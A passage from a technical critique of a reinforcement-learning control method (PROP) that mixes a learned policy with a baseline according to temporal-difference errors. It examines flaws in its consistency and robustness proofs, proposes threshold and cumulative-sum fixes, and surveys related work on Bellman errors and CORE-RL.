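The proof starts from a perfect estimate, for which the expected temporal-difference error is zero at every step. The expected running total $\mathbb E[D_t]$ is therefore also zero. From the budget formula, the gap minus the budget is never more than $\beta/L_Q$ times the running total, so

$$\mathbb E[\eta_t-R_t]\le\frac{\beta}{L_Q}\,\mathbb E[D_t]=0.$$

This inequality is correct. Li and colleagues then apply their Theorem D.1, which bounds the expected loss at step $t$ by the smaller of two quantities, one of which is $\mathbb E[\mu_t]+L_Q\,\mathbb E[\eta_t-R_t]$. The projection lemma's term for forecast errors, $\mu_t$, is zero for a perfect estimate, so they conclude that the regret is zero.

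Theorem D.1 is meant to follow from the projection lemma, but the lemma bounds the loss using $[\eta_t-R_t]^+$, the positive part of the difference, while the theorem uses the difference itself. The two are equal if the budget never exceeds the gap. According to the lemma's proof, this holds by construction. That is true for fixed trust, where the budget is $\lambda$ times the gap, but in the grey-box formula a negative running total makes the budget larger than the gap.

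Increasing the budget beyond the gap has no benefit, because PROP cannot do more than take the learned action. Random noise can therefore lower trust but cannot raise it above 1. The proof wrongly lets an oversized budget in lucky runs offset the cautious actions in unlucky ones.

In the example, the average of $\eta_t-R_t$ at step 100 is about $-0.57$, so the bound in Theorem D.1 implies an expected loss of at most $-1.15$. The bound is wrong, because no action does better than the optimal one and so no loss can be negative. The actual expected loss at that step is 0.84.

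The example also satisfies the paper's assumptions. Costs are positive and change at a limited rate with the action, the action set is convex and bounded, and the surcharge does not depend on earlier steps, so the baseline recovers from any deviation immediately. The consistency half of Theorem 5.4 is therefore false as stated for random transitions. Making $\beta$ tiny does not fix this, because the total is $+1$ after one step with probability one half, and PROP then moves slightly away from the optimal action.

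The version in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, has the same theorem and budget formula. In that version, Li and colleagues also assume that the error in each forecast grows more slowly than the length of the run. This assumption does not affect the example, because the forecasts there have no error. The conference's page for the paper has no correction notice.

A correct bound is not hard to get. If the estimate is perfect, the projection lemma limits the loss at step $t$ to $\beta$ times the positive part of the running total. Suppose no noise term is larger than $\sigma$ in size. The total then has mean zero and a standard deviation of at most $\sigma\sqrt t$, so its positive part averages at most $\sigma\sqrt t/2$. Summing over the run gives

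$$\text{dynamic regret}\le\frac{\beta\sigma}{3}\,T^{3/2}.$$

For a fixed $\beta$, the bound grows faster than $T$ and soon becomes useless, which fits the example. Choosing a smaller $\beta$ for longer runs would repair this. With $\beta=T^{-3/4}$, the bound is $\sigma T^{3/4}/3$. For 10,000 steps of the example, $\beta$ would be 0.001 and the regret at most 333, so the ratio would be below 1.02.

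The drawback of a small $\beta$ is a slow reaction to real faults. At $\beta=0.001$, trust reaches zero only when the running total reaches 2,000, which would take 1,000 steps if a fault added 2 at every step. The proof of the robustness half of the theorem, by contrast, relies on a $\beta$ large enough to bring the budget down to zero.

### Ignoring what luck could explain

The more common remedy in statistics is a threshold. The controller keeps full trust until the running total is higher than noise could plausibly make it, and only then starts to react. Li and colleagues do not consider this, but it takes only a small change to their formula:

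$$R_t=\Big[\eta_t-\frac{\beta}{L_Q}\,[D_t-h]^+\Big]^+,$$

where $h$ is the threshold. Setting $h=0$ gives the same actions as the original rule.

The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality shows how large $h$ should be. It applies to martingales, and the running total is one when the estimate is perfect. If no noise term is larger than $\sigma$ in size, then

$$\Pr\Big(\max_{t\le T}D_t\ge h\Big)\le\exp\Big(-\frac{h^2}{2T\sigma^2}\Big).$$

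The noise terms need not be independent or have the same distribution, and the controller's choices may influence them. This suits a time-varying process, in which each action can depend on everything that happened before.

Setting $h=\sigma\sqrt{2T\ln T}$ makes the right-hand side $1/T$. A false alarm can add at most $L_Q$ times the largest gap to the regret at each of the $T$ steps. Multiplying the total over $T$ steps by the probability $1/T$ bounds the expected regret by $L_Q$ times the largest gap, for any $T$. In the example this bound is 2. For 100 steps the threshold is about 30 and the ratio is at most 1.01, compared with 1.37 for the original rule.

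A threshold also handles the deterministic example in which the forecasts at step 0 were too low by 1. The running total is 1, which is below any reasonable threshold, so trust stays at 1 and the controller loses no performance.

The threshold delays the reduction in trust when the learned policy is bad. Suppose the surcharge is the same but the environment is shifted, with a cost of $x+1+2u$. While the controller follows the learned policy, the errors average $+2$ and the policy loses 2 per step. The total reaches the threshold of 30 after about 16 steps, when the controller has lost about 32. The original rule with $\beta=0.5$ would have reduced its trust after the first step.

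For a run of 10,000 steps, the threshold is 429, which takes about 215 steps to reach. This delay is longer, but it takes up only 2% of the run instead of 16%. Because the threshold grows more slowly than the run length, the loss before the alarm adds less to the ratio of expectations in longer runs. In a run of only 20 steps, the threshold would be 11 and the alarm would come after about 6 steps, nearly a third of the way through.

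A threshold that grows during the run can shorten the delay. After 5 steps the noise in the example cannot add up to more than 5, so waiting for a total of 30 is unnecessarily cautious. Applying the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality to each step separately and adding up the probabilities shows that the threshold $h_t=\sigma\sqrt{4t\ln T}$ also keeps the chance of any false alarm below $1/T$. With this threshold, a fault present from the start of a 100-step run triggers the alarm after about 5 steps instead of 16.

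### Faults that begin late in the run

The growing threshold is less helpful if the environment changes halfway through. By then it has grown to allow for the noise of every earlier step, although those steps contain no information about the change. Earlier good luck may also have left the running total well below zero, so the errors from a new fault must first bring it back to zero. At step 5,000 of the example, the total has a standard deviation of about 71. If it is at $-71$ when the fault begins, the alarm comes about 36 steps later than it would from zero.

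Page's cumulative-sum test avoids both problems. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 as a way of noticing when a production process starts to turn out worse goods. Applied to temporal-difference errors, it replaces the running total with

$$W_t=\max\{0,\;W_{t-1}+\delta_t-k\},\qquad W_0=0,$$

and raises the alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold. The sum can never go below zero, so good surprises do not build up credit against later bad ones. The allowance $k$ is a small positive number that pulls the sum back towards zero as long as the errors are only noise.

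Without the allowance, ignoring good surprises makes false alarms worse. With $k=0$, $W_t$ is the distance between the running total and its lowest point so far, which tends to grow like $\sqrt t$ in pure noise. If PROP used this distance instead of the running total, with no threshold, trust in the perfect policy would eventually be zero almost all the time, and the ratio in the example would tend to 2, the same as for the baseline alone.

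With a positive allowance, noise very rarely takes the sum far from zero. The probability that a rise beginning at a given step ever reaches $h$ is at most $\exp(-2kh/\sigma^2)$. A rise could begin at any of $T$ steps, so the threshold $h=(\sigma^2/k)\ln T$ keeps the chance of a false alarm in the whole run below $1/T$. This threshold grows with the logarithm of the run's length instead of its square root. With $k=0.5$ in the example, it is 9.2 for 100 steps and 18.4 for 10,000.

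The table compares the delays for a fault that adds an average of 2 per step, assuming that the sum is at zero when the fault begins and that there is no noise afterward.

| Rule | 100 steps, fault from the start | 100 steps, fault from halfway | 10,000 steps, fault from the start | 10,000 steps, fault from halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant threshold on the running total | 16 | 16 | 215 | 215 |
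| Growing threshold on the running total | 5 | 18 | 10 | 220 |
| Page's test with $k=0.5$ | 7 | 7 | 13 | 13 |

Page's test is much better than the other two for late faults in long runs, and only slightly slower than the growing threshold at detecting faults that are present from the start.

This test can miss small, persistent errors. If a fault adds 0.4 per step and the allowance is 0.5, the sum still tends back towards zero and the alarm may never come. Without an allowance, the same fault would take the running total past the constant threshold of 429 after about 1,070 steps. A smaller allowance would catch the fault but requires a higher threshold. At $k=0.1$ the threshold for a run of 10,000 steps is 92, and the delay in detecting the larger fault rises from 13 steps to 49. One could also run both tests and react to the first alarm, which at most doubles the chance of a false alarm.

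### Knowing how large the noise can be

All of these thresholds depend on $\sigma$, which the original rule does not need. If the controller's value for $\sigma$ is too low, false alarms return, and if it is too high, real faults go unnoticed for longer.

A noise term reflects all the remaining costs of the run, so it can be much larger than any single cost. Suppose the robot's gearbox slips with probability 0.001 at each step, and each slip adds 1 to the cost of each of the next 50 steps. One slip produces a noise term of nearly 50. For a run of 100 steps, the constant threshold becomes about 1,500. A learned policy that is wrong at every step of the shifted environment adds only about 200 to the running total, so it would never trigger the alarm.

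Freedman's inequality gives a lower threshold when large surprises are rare, as they are here, because it uses the variance of the noise as well as its maximum size. In this case the threshold falls to about 170. The bad policy would still take about 85 steps to reach it, which is most of the run. The controller also needs a rough estimate of how often the gearbox slips to use the inequality.

The controller can sometimes estimate the noise from the errors themselves. In the example with the surcharge, the errors are $-1$ and $+1$ if the learned policy is good, and $+1$ and $+3$ if the controller follows it in the shifted environment. The averages differ but the spread around them is the same, so a constant forecast error does not distort the noise estimate. This works less well if the noise changes during the run, or if the largest errors are so rare that none has occurred yet.

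Partial knowledge of the environment can be even more useful. A controller that knew the surcharge averaged 1 could subtract $x_t-1$ from each temporal-difference error. Every corrected error would then be zero in the matching environment, and $+2$ in the shifted one while the controller followed the learned policy. The controller would need no threshold, even though it knew nothing about how its actions affect the cost.

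## When the learned policy is bad: errors the running total misses

A controller can also make the opposite mistake and keep following a bad policy. The robustness half of Theorem 5.4 is meant to rule this out. Li and colleagues claim that, for some $\beta>0$, PROP with grey-box advice has a ratio of expectations of at most $\mathrm{ROB}+o(1)$, however wrong the value estimate is. The $o(1)$ term vanishes as the run gets longer. The proof is based on a good idea but has gaps, and in some environments the controller never settles on the better policy.

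### The argument for robustness

The proof relies on the link between the running total $D_t$ and the projection lemma's forecast-error terms $\mu_s$. Without noise, $D_t$ differs from their sum only by the value errors at the two ends, so if no forecast is off by more than $\Delta$,

$$\Big|D_t-\sum_{s=0}^{t-1}\mu_s\Big|\le 2\Delta.$$

(Li and colleagues arrange the sum slightly differently and get $\Delta$.) A large sum of the $\mu_s$ must therefore be visible in the running total.

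The proof splits into two cases. If the $\mu_s$ add up to at most $\Delta$ over the run, Li and colleagues conclude that the regret is at most a constant multiple of $\Delta$, so the ratio is $1+O(\Delta/T)$. Otherwise the sum passes $\Delta$ at some step $m$, and the running total is then positive. They argue that some $\beta$ brings the trust budget to zero at that point, and that PROP plays the baseline's action from then on. The regret is at most about $\Delta$ before step $m$ and equals the baseline's regret afterwards, apart from a constant for the step where PROP switches. The optimal cost grows in proportion to $T$, so dividing by it gives a ratio of $\mathrm{ROB}+O((\Delta+\gamma)/T)$.

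This works in the one-state example with actions from $-1$ to 1 and a shifted cost of $3+2u$. The learned action $u=1$ is forecast to cost 1 but costs 5, so the first error is 4. With $\beta=0.5$ and $L_Q=2$, trust drops to zero at once. The baseline's action then costs 3, as forecast, so every later error is zero and trust stays at zero. PROP's total cost is $3T+2$, a ratio of $3+2/T$, and $\mathrm{ROB}$ is 3.

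### Trust that comes back

In the original shifted environment, with a cost of $1+2u$ and actions from 0 to 1, the baseline's action costs 1 instead of the forecast 3. Each time PROP takes this action, the error of $-2$ lowers the running total, so the baseline's lower-than-forecast cost makes PROP start to trust the learned policy again.

The table gives the trust coefficient in the first five steps, and the total cost of a 100-step run:

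| $\beta$ | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 243 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 202 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 201 |
| 1 or more | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 200 |

The baseline alone would cost 100 and the learned policy alone 300. No choice of $\beta$ gets PROP below 200, because the average action tends to 0.5 for every $\beta$ above 0. The error is $4u-2$, so the running total rises when $u$ is above 0.5 and falls when it is below. A rising total lowers $u$ and a falling total raises it, which keeps the total within fixed limits for any given $\beta$. The average error therefore tends to zero, so the average of $u$ tends to 0.5. The cost tends to 2 per step, the same as with a fixed trust of 0.5.

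The proof fails in both of its cases here. With $\beta=0.5$, the $\mu_s$ add up to 2 and no forecast is off by more than 2, so the first case applies and the regret should stay below a constant, but it is $T+1$. The first case leaves out a term in the projection lemma, the forecast loss from not following the learned action completely, which is 1 per step at $u=0.5$. With $\beta=1$, trust falls to zero after the first step, as the second case requires. Li and colleagues assume that it stays there, but it returns to 1 one step later.

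Whether the example contradicts the theorem depends on what $\mathrm{ROB}$ means. Li and colleagues claim in their introduction that, in any environment, PROP's ratio can approach the better policy's ratio. If $\mathrm{ROB}$ is the baseline's ratio in the example's environment, it equals 1, and PROP's ratio of 2 contradicts the claim.

Their formal definition makes $\mathrm{ROB}$ an upper bound on the baseline's worst ratio over a class of environments. If the class includes the matching environment, where the baseline costs 3 per step and the optimal policy costs 1, then $\mathrm{ROB}=3$ and the theorem allows a ratio of 2. On this reading, the example doesn't contradict the theorem, but the guarantee is very weak, because always following the learned policy also has a worst ratio of 3 over these two environments.

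PROP's average cost stays below 3 because it tends to the average forecast as the average error tends to zero, and no action between the two policies' suggestions has a forecast above the baseline's 3. PROP therefore does no worse than the baseline would if the estimate were right, but this helps little when the baseline's actual cost is far below its forecast.

This kind of mistake seems quite likely in practice. A learned policy rejects the baseline's action because that action's estimated cost is higher. If the baseline's action is actually better, the estimate must be too low for the learned action, too high for the baseline's, or both. The training data may well contain few examples of the baseline's actions, in which case training would not have corrected an overestimate of their cost.

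Ignoring negative errors would stop trust from returning, but noise would then eventually destroy trust in a perfect policy too.

### No fixed β is always large enough

Even if trust never returned, the second case would need a different argument to show that trust reaches zero. The proof shows only that the running total $D_t$ is positive, but trust reaches zero only if $\beta\ge L_Q\eta_t/D_t$. With $L_Q=2$ and an action gap $\eta_t$ of 1, a running total of 2 requires $\beta=1$, a total of 0.1 requires 20 and a total of 0.001 requires 2,000. The required $\beta$ grows without limit as the total approaches zero, and a user has to choose $\beta$ before the run, without knowing the total.

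This gap is fairly easy to close by waiting for a larger total. Once the $\mu_s$ add up to $2\Delta+L_Q\gamma/\beta$, the running total is at least $L_Q\gamma/\beta$, which brings trust to zero for any gap up to $\gamma$. For a fixed $\beta$, the extra wait adds only a constant, which matters less as the run gets longer.

Even with the smaller $\beta=T^{-3/4}$ that allows for noise, the extra total grows more slowly than $T$. Waiting does nothing about returning trust, however.

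### A bad policy with no errors at all

The constant $\Delta$ causes a more serious problem. In the preprint, Li and colleagues derive it from their first assumption, but that assumption concerns only the costs and does not limit the value estimate. In the proceedings version, they add the missing assumption that forecast errors grow more slowly than $T$.

The robustness half needs this condition. Take the shifted environment again, and raise every forecast by 2 for each remaining step:

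$$\widetilde Q_t(u)=3(T-t)+2(1-u).$$

The lowest forecast is still at $u=1$, so the learned policy chooses the same actions as before. The temporal-difference error becomes

$$\delta_t=(1+2u)+3(T-t)-\big[3(T-t+1)+2(1-u)\big]=4u-4,$$

where $u$ is the action at step $t-1$. At $u=1$ the error is zero. PROP starts with full trust, sees no error and keeps full trust for the whole run, for any $\beta$. It pays 3 per step, while the baseline would pay 1.

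This time, the theorem fails even if $\mathrm{ROB}$ is read as a worst case. The new estimate is exact in an environment with a cost of $5-2u$, where the best action costs 3 and the baseline's costs 5. The baseline's worst ratio over that environment and the shifted one is $5/3$, but PROP's ratio in the shifted one is 3. The condition in the proceedings version excludes this estimate because the estimate's forecast at the start is too high by $2T$.

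The errors are zero because the learned policy costs 3 per step, as the estimate predicts. Zero errors do not rule out a policy with a lower cost. The estimate is wrong about the baseline's action, for which it predicts a cost of 5 in the current step when the actual cost is 1. Playing that action once would produce an error of $-4$, which would only lower the running total, so PROP would still not reduce its trust.

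A check over all actions would expose the problem. *CC-AOS* (2026), a paper on when to stop a process that runs for a limited time, proves a result that carries over to this setting. If the value at the end is exact and every earlier forecast satisfies the Bellman equation up to some residual, the value error is at most the sum of each step's largest residual. In the example, the forecast at step $t$ is $3(T-t)$, but the lowest achievable cost of a step plus the next forecast is $1+3(T-t-1)$. The residual is therefore 2 at every step, and the sum is $2T$, which equals the value error at the start. The controller doesn't detect these residuals because they come from an action it never takes.

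Even an estimate that overstates the cost of each step by only 1% fails the condition, because its error at the start grows in proportion to $T$. The original estimate for the shifted environment recommends the worst action at every step but passes, because none of its forecasts is off by more than 2. The theorem therefore covers estimates that are wrong about actions but roughly right about total costs. The definition of robustness refers to estimates that are "arbitrarily wrong", which would include far more.

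Forecasts that are too low are easier to catch, because following the learned policy then makes the running total rise.

### Small Bellman errors, large value errors

Trained value estimates can also be self-consistent but wrong. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) tested how well the Bellman error (the exact temporal-difference error) indicates the value error. They trained networks to predict a fixed policy's total discounted reward, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99.

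The tests used five simulated robots that moved deterministically, so randomness in their movements could not affect the results. The policy being evaluated was a fully trained expert. One training method, Bellman residual minimisation, directly reduces the squared Bellman errors. Another, fitted Q-evaluation, repeatedly trains the network towards the reward plus an older copy of the network's forecast at the next step. The training data came either from the expert or from noisy versions of it. At a noise level of 0.5, half of the actions were completely random and the rest had substantial random changes.

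Results for two of the robots are below. The value error is a fraction of the average true value, so 0.50 means that the forecasts were off by half that average:

| Robot | Training data | Method | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Expert | Residual minimisation | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah | Expert | Fitted Q-evaluation | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah | Noise 0.5 | Residual minimisation | 0.09 | 0.50 |
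| HalfCheetah | Noise 0.5 | Fitted Q-evaluation | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid | Expert | Residual minimisation | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| Humanoid | Expert | Fitted Q-evaluation | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid | Noise 0.5 | Residual minimisation | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Humanoid | Noise 0.5 | Fitted Q-evaluation | 483.69 | 0.10 |

For the humanoid with noisy data, residual minimisation's Bellman error was nearly 7,000 times smaller than fitted Q-evaluation's, but its value error was about six times larger. Residual minimisation also had a lower Bellman error with noisy data than with the expert's data, but its value error was ten times higher.

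One reason is that errors with the same sign cancel in the Bellman error. If every forecast is 100 too high, the Bellman error is only $100-0.99\times100=1$. If the forecasts are off by 1 in random directions, the average size of the Bellman error is also about 1. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that with a discount of 0.99, the average size of the value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100 times that of the Bellman error. They came close to both limits when they trained and tested networks on a single run of 1,000 steps.

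This objection applies less to PROP, which adds up signed errors instead of measuring their size. Fujimoto and colleagues also show that the value error equals the expected discounted sum of the signed Bellman errors that follow under the same policy. This is the discounted counterpart of the telescoping sum for $D_t$. But a constant bias still enters the running total too late to affect any action.

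Missing data is a bigger problem for PROP. In one of the paper's examples, every reward is zero and the data contain only one move between two states. Whatever value is estimated for the first state, the second state's value can be chosen to make the Bellman error on the data zero, however wrong the estimate is. A controller that follows the learned policy has much the same problem, because its data never include the baseline's actions.

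In these tests, Fujimoto and colleagues did find a strong correlation between Bellman error and value error when the data came from the expert itself and the same method had trained all the estimates. Rising errors during a run are therefore still a useful warning about a given estimate. But an engineer should not choose between two estimates by the size of their errors alone.

### What later work replied

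Zitovsky and colleagues (2022) argue in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* that Bellman errors can be useful for choosing between estimates, and that earlier results were poor because the errors were estimated and used incorrectly. The 2023 version of their paper describes a remedy, supervised Bellman validation, which splits the recorded runs into 80% for training and 20% for validation. A regression then learns the average of the reward plus the next forecast, so the comparison no longer relies on single noisy transitions. Experiments on recorded Atari games support the method.

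The regression needs a suitable model. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that this kind of estimate is reliable only if the regression can represent the Bellman target of every candidate. *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats the choice of such a model as another unsolved selection problem. Zitovsky and colleagues answer that a regression can be tuned on held-out data in the ordinary way, which seems fair when there are many recorded runs, but a controller with one run has none to set aside. An engineer could use the method before deployment, but would learn little from it about an environment that changed after the recordings.

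Under some conditions, small Bellman errors do imply a good policy. *Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning?* (2024) shows that if the system is stable and the value estimate is already close to optimal, the policy's loss is at most proportional to the square of the Bellman error, so halving the error cuts the bound on the loss to a quarter. This is encouraging for a well-trained policy in the environment it was trained for, but it does not help after a large shift in the environment, when the estimate may be far from optimal.

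The choice of sampled states also matters. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) reports that earlier experiments found the Bellman error a poor guide unless the sampled states match those the optimal policy would visit. A bad learned policy visits other states, so its errors are least informative when the policy is bad.

Correcting the forecasts afterwards has limits too. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies corrections that depend only on the forecast, so states with the same forecast get the same correction. This can remove a systematic error those states share, but it cannot give them different forecasts. If two equally common states both have a forecast of 10 and their true values are 5 and 15, the forecast already matches their average value and the correction changes nothing.

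### False cost readings

So far the controller has observed the true cost, but a faulty sensor or an attacker can make the estimate or the running total wrong even when the policy and the environment are fine. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, study standard temporal-difference learning when an attacker has a small probability of replacing each reward with a false one. They prove that the attacker can make the learned values converge to anything the model can represent. In their simulation, the error could be large even when only 1 reward in 1,000 was false.

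This happens because the method averages its observations. If the true cost is 1 and one reading in 1,000 reports 10,001, the average is 11. Maity and Mitra's alternative divides past readings into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. It also discards implausibly large results. The remaining error depends on how often readings are false but not on how far off they are, and Maity and Mitra prove that no method can remove it completely.

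PROP does not retrain its estimate, but it uses every reading in its running total without checking it. In the matching environment with $\beta=0.5$, one reading that is 4 too high removes all trust in a perfect policy for the rest of the run. Low readings are less dangerous, because costs are positive and the controller can reject any reading below zero. In the shifted environment, an attacker who reports the learned policy's cost of 3 as 0 turns an error of $+2$ into $-1$. The attacker would then have to falsify readings on about two thirds of the steps to keep the total from rising. False state readings could do more damage in both directions, because they also change the forecasts.

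Capping each error would limit the damage. With a cap of 1, the reading that was 4 too high would reduce trust only to 0.75. But real large costs would also count for less, so a policy that causes rare accidents would look better than it is. Maity and Mitra's method has a similar difficulty with rare costs. It also requires the false-reading rate and the time the process takes to settle, and it assumes that the process does not change over time.

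### Switching once

A simpler rule avoids the problem of returning trust. The controller follows the learned policy completely until the running total reaches a noise threshold $h$, then follows the baseline for the rest of the run. This is a sketch of a possible repair, not a published result, but its guarantee would follow from a short argument.

Let $\tau$ be the step at which the controller switches, or $T$ if it never does. Before the switch there is no forecast loss, because the controller always takes the learned action. Its regret is then the sum of the $\mu_s$, which equals the running total apart from the value errors at the two ends and the noise. The noise has mean zero, even though $\tau$ depends on it, because the controller cannot foresee future draws. If no single error exceeds $d$, the total is at most $h+d$ at the switch. This gives

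$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{s=0}^{\tau-1}c_s(x_s,u_s)+V^*_\tau(x_\tau)\Big]\le J^*+h+d+2\Delta.$$

Now suppose that, from any state where the switch can happen, the baseline's expected remaining cost is at most $\kappa$ times the lowest achievable. Replacing $V^*_\tau$ with the baseline's cost multiplies the left-hand side by at most $\kappa$, so

$$J(\text{switch once})\le\kappa\,\big(J^*+h+d+2\Delta\big).$$

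With the constant threshold $h=\sigma\sqrt{2T\ln T}$, the ratio tends to at most $\kappa$ as the run gets longer, provided that $J^*$ grows in proportion to $T$ and that $d$ and $\Delta$ grow more slowly. $\kappa$ describes the baseline in the actual environment, not in the worst environment of a class. In the shifted environment $\kappa$ is 1, so the rule's ratio tends to at most 1, which PROP does not achieve.

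Adding the random surcharge to the shifted environment shows how the methods compare under noise. In a 100-step run, the loss before the alarm is about 32 and the optimal cost is 199, so the ratio of total cost to optimal cost is 1.16. For 10,000 steps the ratio is about 1.02. PROP's average action still tends to 0.5 in this environment, so its ratio tends to 1.5. If the learned policy is perfect, the expected loss from false alarms is still at most 2, even though the switch is permanent.

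The rule needs a good value for $\sigma$ and a $\Delta$ that is small compared with $T$. In the example with zero errors, it would never switch away from the learned policy. The baseline must also be able to take over from any state the learned policy has reached. For linear systems, Li and colleagues' limit on how far the robot can stray also applies before the switch, with the largest action gap in place of the trust budget. If the robot has already fallen over and cannot get up, $\kappa$ may be very large and switching comes too late.

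Page's test could trigger the switch sooner after a late fault, but its guarantee would be weaker. If it never raises an alarm, the running total can still reach $h+kT$, where $k$ is the test's allowance, so a bad policy could lose up to about $k$ per step indefinitely. The constant threshold does not allow this steady loss. Earlier good surprises are not a serious problem for it either, because the total cannot fall below $-2\Delta$ except through luck while the controller follows the learned policy.

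Switching permanently works poorly when the problem is temporary. After a brief gust of wind, the controller would use the baseline for the rest of the run, even if the learned policy was excellent again a few steps later. One false reading above the threshold would have the same effect, so a cap on each error matters more for this rule than for PROP. The rule also never mixes the two policies' actions. In Li and Sun's charging test, PROP did better than either policy alone before the shift. If that gain came from mixing the two schedules, a controller that switches only once would lose it.

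## Other formulas that turn temporal-difference errors into trust

PROP adds up signed errors from the whole run. Four years earlier, Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, had set trust with a simpler formula that uses only the size of the latest error. Their algorithm, CORE-RL, mixes the actions of a learned policy and a baseline while the learned policy is still training:

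$$u_t=\frac{1}{1+w_t}\,\widetilde u_t+\frac{w_t}{1+w_t}\,\bar u_t,\qquad w_t=w_{\max}\big(1-e^{-C|\delta_t|}\big).$$

Cheng and colleagues write $\lambda$ for $w_t$, but this weight applies to the baseline, so a higher value means less trust in the learned policy. The trust coefficient is $1/(1+w_t)$. After an error of zero, CORE-RL follows the learned policy completely. As errors grow, $w_t$ approaches $w_{\max}$, so trust never falls below $1/(1+w_{\max})$. The constant $C$ sets how quickly trust drops.

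The error $\delta_t$ comes from the previous step, because the current step's error depends on a state the controller has not reached yet. Cheng and colleagues assume that consecutive states are close enough for their errors to be similar. They also assume deterministic dynamics, so a large error cannot result from an unlucky transition.

CORE-RL mainly aims to make training more reliable, because deep reinforcement learning can succeed in one run and fail in the next, depending on the random starting point. Mixing in the baseline divides the variance of the policy updates by $(1+w)^2$, which is 25 for a weight of $w = 4$, but also biases the result towards the baseline.

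### Adaptive and fixed weights in tests

Cheng and colleagues compared the adaptive formula with several fixed weights, a comparison missing from the tests of PROP. They used three tasks, with DDPG as the main learner. In the first, the controller balances a pole on a moving cart. The baseline comes from a linear model whose masses and lengths are off by about 60%.

In the second, the controller sets the acceleration of the fourth car in a chain of five and tries to save fuel without colliding. The data are GPS recordings from an 8-mile stretch of public road, cut into ten-second episodes. The baseline either accelerates at 2.5 or brakes at 5 to keep away from both neighbours. The other cars presumably repeat their recorded motion, so the car behind cannot react if the controlled car brakes hard.

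The third task is a racing simulator in which the controller reads 29 sensors and sets the steering, acceleration and brakes. The baseline is a set of simple linear controllers that can complete a lap, but only slowly.

| Task | Training runs per setting | Best fixed weight | Trust at that weight | Result of the adaptive formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 6 | about 4 | 0.2 | High reward, low variance |
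| Car-following | 6 | about 5 | 0.17 | High reward, low variance |
| Racing | 5 | intermediate | – | Best policy of all settings |

The adaptive formula clearly beat the best fixed weight only in racing. In the other two tasks it did about as well as a good fixed weight. Its practical advantage would be avoiding the search for that weight, but the formula has two constants of its own, and the paper does not give their values. The paper compares adaptive and fixed weights only in charts and descriptions, so the size of the gain in racing is hard to judge.

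The best fixed weights gave the learned policy little influence, but the policy was training on the mixed actions, so it could learn to suggest larger actions to make up for its small share. Lower variance also helped it train. Neither effect applies to a frozen policy, so these weights are a poor guide to how much a controller should trust one.

### A stability theorem for a given weight

Cheng and colleagues also prove a stability theorem. It requires a baseline from H-infinity control, a method that designs controllers for the worst possible disturbance. The proof treats the learned policy as one more disturbance, much as Li and colleagues do for predictive control. Suppose that the action gap is at most $g$ and that the errors of the linear model are at most $d$. The theorem then states that the state $s$, measured from its target, converges to the region

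$$\|s\|\le\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(2\|P\|\,d+\frac{2}{1+w}\,\|PB\|\,g\Big),$$

where $B$ describes how actions move the system, and $P$ and $\sigma$ come from the design of the baseline. At $w=4$, the learned policy contributes a fifth as much to this limit as it does at $w=0$. (The proof shows that a quadratic measure of the state falls outside this region. The distance itself may still rise for a while, so the state can go somewhat beyond the stated limit.)

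The theorem takes $w$ as given. The proof still works if $w$ changes over time, but only with the lowest value that $w$ can take. In the adaptive formula that value is zero, because $w$ is zero after any step with no error, so the formula has the same limit as full trust in the learned policy. In the cart-and-pole simulations, the largest deviation from the target shrank as the weight rose, but those simulations used fixed weights.

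### The latest error in the one-state example

Let $w_{\max}=9$ and $C=1$, and suppose each error is computed from the forecast for the action the controller took. In the shifted environment, CORE-RL starts with $u=1$, where the error is 2. Then $w=9(1-e^{-2})\approx7.8$, so the next action is about 0.11. The action settles near 0.125, where the error is $-1.5$ and $w$ is 7. The cost is 1.25 per step, compared with 2 for PROP and 1 for the baseline.

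CORE-RL does better here because it ignores the sign of the temporal-difference error. PROP restores trust in the learned policy when an outcome is better than expected, whereas CORE-RL lowers trust after any unexpected outcome. Lowering trust is correct in this case because the estimate is wrong.

However, ignoring the sign makes random noise very harmful. In the matching environment with the random surcharge of 0 or 2, every error has size 1, so $w$ is 5.7 and trust in the perfect policy stays near 0.15 for the whole run. The ratio of expectations is about 1.85, worse than PROP's 1.5 and not much better than the baseline's 2.

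Different constants would not solve this. The curve $1-e^{-C|\delta|}$ flattens as errors grow, so an error of 1.5 can never have more than 1.5 times the weight of an error of 1. For trust to settle at 0.125 in the shifted environment, an error of 1.5 must have a weight of 7. An error of 1 then has a weight of at least 4.7, which limits trust in the perfect policy to 0.18.

Noise can also increase trust in a bad policy. Suppose the shifted environment has the same random surcharge, trust is at 0.125, and the next two surcharges are both 2. Each surcharge adds 1 to an error that would otherwise be well below zero, which brings the error closer to zero. Trust rises to 0.22 and then to 0.50, although both costs were higher than expected.

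The lack of memory helps after a brief fault. If one cost reading in the noise-free matching environment is 4 too high, trust drops to 0.10 for one step and then returns to 1, whereas in PROP it does not recover.

This recovery depends on whether the old forecast is for the action taken or for the one the learned policy suggested, which Cheng and colleagues' formula does not specify. If it is for the suggested action, the extra cost of acting cautiously looks like a forecast error. After the false reading, the controller takes an action of 0.10, which costs 1.8 more than the forecast for $u=1$. This new error keeps trust low at the next step, and trust stays near 0.12 permanently, even though the estimate is perfect.

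### Averaging the size of errors

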